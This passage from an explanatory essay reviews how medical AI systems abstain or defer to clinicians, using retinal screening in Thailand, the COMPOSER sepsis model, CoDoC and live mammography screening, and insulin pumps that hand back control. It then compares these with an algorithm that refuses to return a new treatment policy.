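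The thresholds therefore vary between diseases and patients. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Withholding treatment also does more harm when a patient is severely ill. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers have no agreed method for determining the therapeutic threshold, so the precision of the formulas can be misleading.

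Chow's rule gives each abstention a fixed penalty, but here the value of abstaining depends on what the doctor will learn from the test. If the test flagged sick and healthy people equally often, it would not be worth doing at any probability of disease, and the doctor would have to decide whether to treat from current knowledge.

### Eye photographs that the software would not grade

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early detection and treatment can often prevent. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the introduction of Google's screening software at eleven clinics in Thailand, mainly by observing and interviewing nurses. Before the software arrived, a nurse photographed and assessed each patient's eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, whose answer could take weeks. Most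 nurses felt comfortable judging whether disease was present, though Beede and colleagues found that their ability to do so varied.

The software could grade an image within minutes, but in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Nurses were working quickly, often in rooms they could not darken properly. Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and some were frustrated because they could see no disease in the rejected ones. Some discouraged patients from joining the study to spare them the trip.

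The software may have been right to reject these images, because a guess from a blurred photograph could miss disease. The problem was that the new rule then sent the patient to a hospital, when an ophthalmologist could often have made some use of the poor image. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) describes a remedy that did not require changing the algorithm. Specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary.

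Beede and colleagues did not measure how many patients missed treatment because of a rejected image. A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. The software was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show how many resulted from abstention.

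### A sepsis model that answers "indeterminate"

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early antibiotics can save lives. Software that predicts sepsis tends to produce many false alarms, especially when a hospital's patients or record-keeping differ from those in the training data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed a model called COMPOSER to recognise such unfamiliar cases. Every hour, it processes a patient's record as follows:

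1. A neural network condenses vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers.
2. The model compares this list with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without.
3. For each set, it calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new case.
4. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, it labels the case "indeterminate". Otherwise, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis.

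Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on records from intensive care units and emergency departments at two US medical centres. It labelled about 20% of hourly readings from patients without sepsis as indeterminate, and about 8% of those from patients developing it. Both rates were higher in intensive care (25% to 28% and 12% to 14%) than in emergency departments (14% to 16% and 7% to 10%). The rates probably exceed 5% because the researchers selected the stored examples partly for complete data and accurate predictions, which can make an ordinary record look unusual by comparison.

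Across the patient groups studied, the model labelled every relevant reading indeterminate for a median of only 1.1% of patients with sepsis. It gave at least one prediction in time for the rest.

In the second centre's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is less than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. Abstention may not account for the whole improvement, because COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements. The results table covers about 4.9 million readings, although the model processed over 6 million. The difference roughly matches the number of indeterminate readings, so the published specificity probably describes only the readings the model classified.

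Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, so that the software could recommend a specific action, such as another blood test. Without such advice, staff might treat "indeterminate" as a prediction of no sepsis.

### What the mortality study can show

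Two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER in December 2022. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 1,152 patients with sepsis in the following 145 days with 5,065 from the previous 705 days. The software alerted nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. Nurses received fewer than two alerts a month each, on average, and closed about 6% without responding. In more than half the cases, they answered that they would notify a doctor immediately.

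The death rate after the launch was 9.5%. A statistical model that adjusted for season, severity and other factors predicted 11.4% without the alerts (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to about 22 lives. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so only 0.8 points of the estimated benefit are an actual fall. The other 1.1 points are a predicted rise that did not happen. A rise is plausible because the period after the launch was mostly winter, but no emergency department continued without the software, so there is no comparison group to confirm it.

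The death rate fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other. Staff also followed more of the recommended steps for treating sepsis (53% compared with an expected 48%), and patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor. These changes make a real benefit more believable, but it could have come from the predictions, from greater attention to sepsis, or from both. The study did not include a version of COMPOSER that always gave a prediction, so it cannot show whether abstaining saved lives. Boussina and colleagues also did not measure the effects on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, who might have received unnecessary antibiotics.

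### Deciding which scans a radiologist should read

A system that declines a case because its confidence is low doesn't consider whether the clinician will do better. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built a system called CoDoC that learns from past cases when clinicians do better than the AI. For each past case, it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for people with and without the disease. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. The user chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

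Few cases in such data are positive. For British breast screening, CoDoC learned from 12,169 mammograms, of which 243 showed cancer. With so few positives, a simple search for the best cut-offs can fit chance patterns, so CoDoC smooths its estimates to reduce this problem.

Dvijotham and colleagues then tested CoDoC on records from 25,856 other women. In British screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and another gives an opinion if necessary. When CoDoC passed uncertain cases to this full process, the average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Recalls for further examination fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and the rate of cancer detection stayed the same.

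The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of them. The other two were already so much better than the radiologists that deferral could not help. Even a very flexible deferral rule fitted to the test data itself achieved almost no improvement. Abstention based on confidence is useful only if the fallback does better than the system at some confidence scores, and a hospital can check this on old records before it adopts such a system.

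These results come from replaying past decisions. They assume that radiologists would read a mammogram the same way if they saw only the difficult third. RSNA, a society of radiologists, describes another method, simulated by a Dutch team, in which the AI decides alone when its uncertainty is low and two radiologists read the rest. It reduced the workload by 38% without changing recalls or cancer detection. But Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms for which the AI was uncertain. Their average error rate would therefore underestimate how often they make mistakes on the cases handed to them.

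### Results from live screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is the largest prospective study, with 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the remaining 42% untagged. It alerted radiologists if they were about to dismiss a highly suspicious mammogram. Radiologists still read every mammogram and chose each time whether to use the software.

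After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Recall rates were about the same. The extra cancers included 0.6 per 1,000 women that were very early growths inside the milk ducts. Not all of these become dangerous, so some of the benefit is uncertain. The study was also not randomised, and radiologists used the software more often for mammograms that it tagged as normal.

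Radiologists may have looked less carefully at mammograms after seeing the "normal" tag. They spent an average of 39 seconds on these mammograms, compared with 67 seconds on the others. When at least one radiologist used the software, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with this tag, or 13 per 100,000. When neither did, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the radiologists' choice of cases may explain it.

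A trial of 31,301 women, published in March 2026, tested a workflow in which the AI alone cleared low-risk mammograms. Every woman's mammogram also went through standard double reading, so no one depended on the AI alone. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that with the AI, radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms and detected 15% more cancers, but recalls rose by almost 15%. The trial was designed to show that the AI workflow would not meaningfully increase recalls, and the workflow failed on that measure.

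A threshold that works on old records may also need adjusting in use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. They had to recalibrate its threshold because the new mammograms differed too much from the earlier ones. For a system that abstains, such a shift can change both the error rate and the number of cases that staff must handle.

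### Insulin pumps that hand back control

An automated insulin pump adjusts insulin delivery every few minutes, using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first commercial system of this kind. It left automatic mode if, for example, the sensor needed calibration or the pump had delivered its maximum dose for too long. The user then had to manage the insulin until automatic mode resumed. Among 58 people who had used the pump for three months, it left automatic mode about four times a week.

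The pump worked. In the trial that led to its approval, adults spent about 1.2 more hours a day with blood sugar in the target range, as *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports. The same review notes that users had to calibrate the sensor two to four times a day. Many gave up:

- In a group of young users, 30% had stopped using automatic mode by six months, according to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020). Average time in automatic mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% in the sixth.
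- In another study, 33% had stopped by 12 months, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*.
- At one hospital clinic, 16 of 83 patients stopped within months. They mainly blamed frequent calibrations and forced exits from automatic mode, according to the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019).

*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* lists other reasons besides handovers: supply problems, discomfort from wearing the device and disappointment with the results. The young users in the first group also wore their sensors less over time, and automatic mode cannot run without a sensor.

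A system can lose more of its benefit because users abandon it than because it abstains. Suppose a pump runs automatically 85% of the time for people who keep using it, but a third of users give up. Averaged over everyone who started, the pump runs automatically 57% of the time. A manufacturer that measures only current users will still find 85%.

Medtronic's later 780G gives automatic correction doses, has fewer alarms and is simpler to operate, according to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*. In real-world studies reviewed in *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024), 670G users spent 63% to 90% of their time in automatic mode, compared with 90% to 99% for users of the 780G and several other systems. The review also describes a randomised comparison of the two pumps in 113 young people, whose blood sugar was in range 67%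 of the time with the 780G and 63% with the 670G. The newer pump's convenience therefore did not come at the expense of blood sugar control. Several features changed at once, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of fewer handovers.

### Comparing these cases with a refused policy

The systems in this section differ from a refused policy, and from one another, in who takes over and what waiting can add:

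| What the system declines | Who or what takes over | What waiting can add |
|---|---|---|
| A poor eye photograph | A specialist, possibly far away | A better image or an examination |
| An unfamiliar sepsis reading | Hospital staff | New measurements within hours |
| An uncertain mammogram | One or more radiologists | Usually only their own reading |
| Automatic control of insulin | The user, at any time of day | A new calibration or sensor reading |
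| A new policy | The baseline policy | New records, if they are informative |

Refusing to return a policy creates less extra work than most of these abstentions. The insulin pump interrupted its users several times a week, whereas a clinic that gets no new dosing rule keeps using the old one. The pump's discontinuation rates are therefore weak evidence that people will abandon algorithms that refuse. But a specialist can examine a patient whose photograph the software rejected, while after a refused policy the clinic treats every patient as it did before.

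Waiting after a refusal is also less certain to produce useful information than it is in the clinic. A doctor orders a test to help decide on treatment, and COMPOSER receives new measurements as the patient's condition changes. After an algorithm refuses to return a policy, new records help only if they contain evidence about the alternatives, which the pretrial rule in Wisconsin never produced. In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, keeping such a rule is a decision not to treat rather than a decision to test, and the user should judge it by the harm it allows to continue.

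Medical researchers can often record the harm of abstaining. Dvijotham and colleagues, for instance, had up to 39 months of follow-up, which revealed cancers that the original readings had missed. But some harms do not appear in a system's own data, such as when a patient in Thailand never travels to the specialist. After a policy is refused, the records show how patients fared under the baseline but not how they would have fared under the candidate. An organisation can estimate this from the test data, or measure it in a trial that continues after the refusal.

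The largest difference is that a doctor's mistake in withholding a drug affects one patient, while a mistake about a policy affects everyone it covers. The doctor can also reconsider the next day, when the patient is better or worse. The closest medical equivalent to a decision about a policy is therefore the decision to adopt a new system, which hospitals make using studies like those above.

COMPOSER shows how much such a decision can depend on the choice of baseline. If the requirement is that deaths not increase, with δ = 0.05, the study's statistical model would support adoption, because it gives a 1.4% probability that chance alone produced the apparent benefit. A simple comparison with the death rate before the launch gives about 20%, and the hospital would have to refuse. In the 2026 mammography trial, an algorithm with a strict limit on recalls would have rejected the new workflow,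 and screening would have continued to find 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.3. The researchers could measure that loss only because they applied both methods to every woman.
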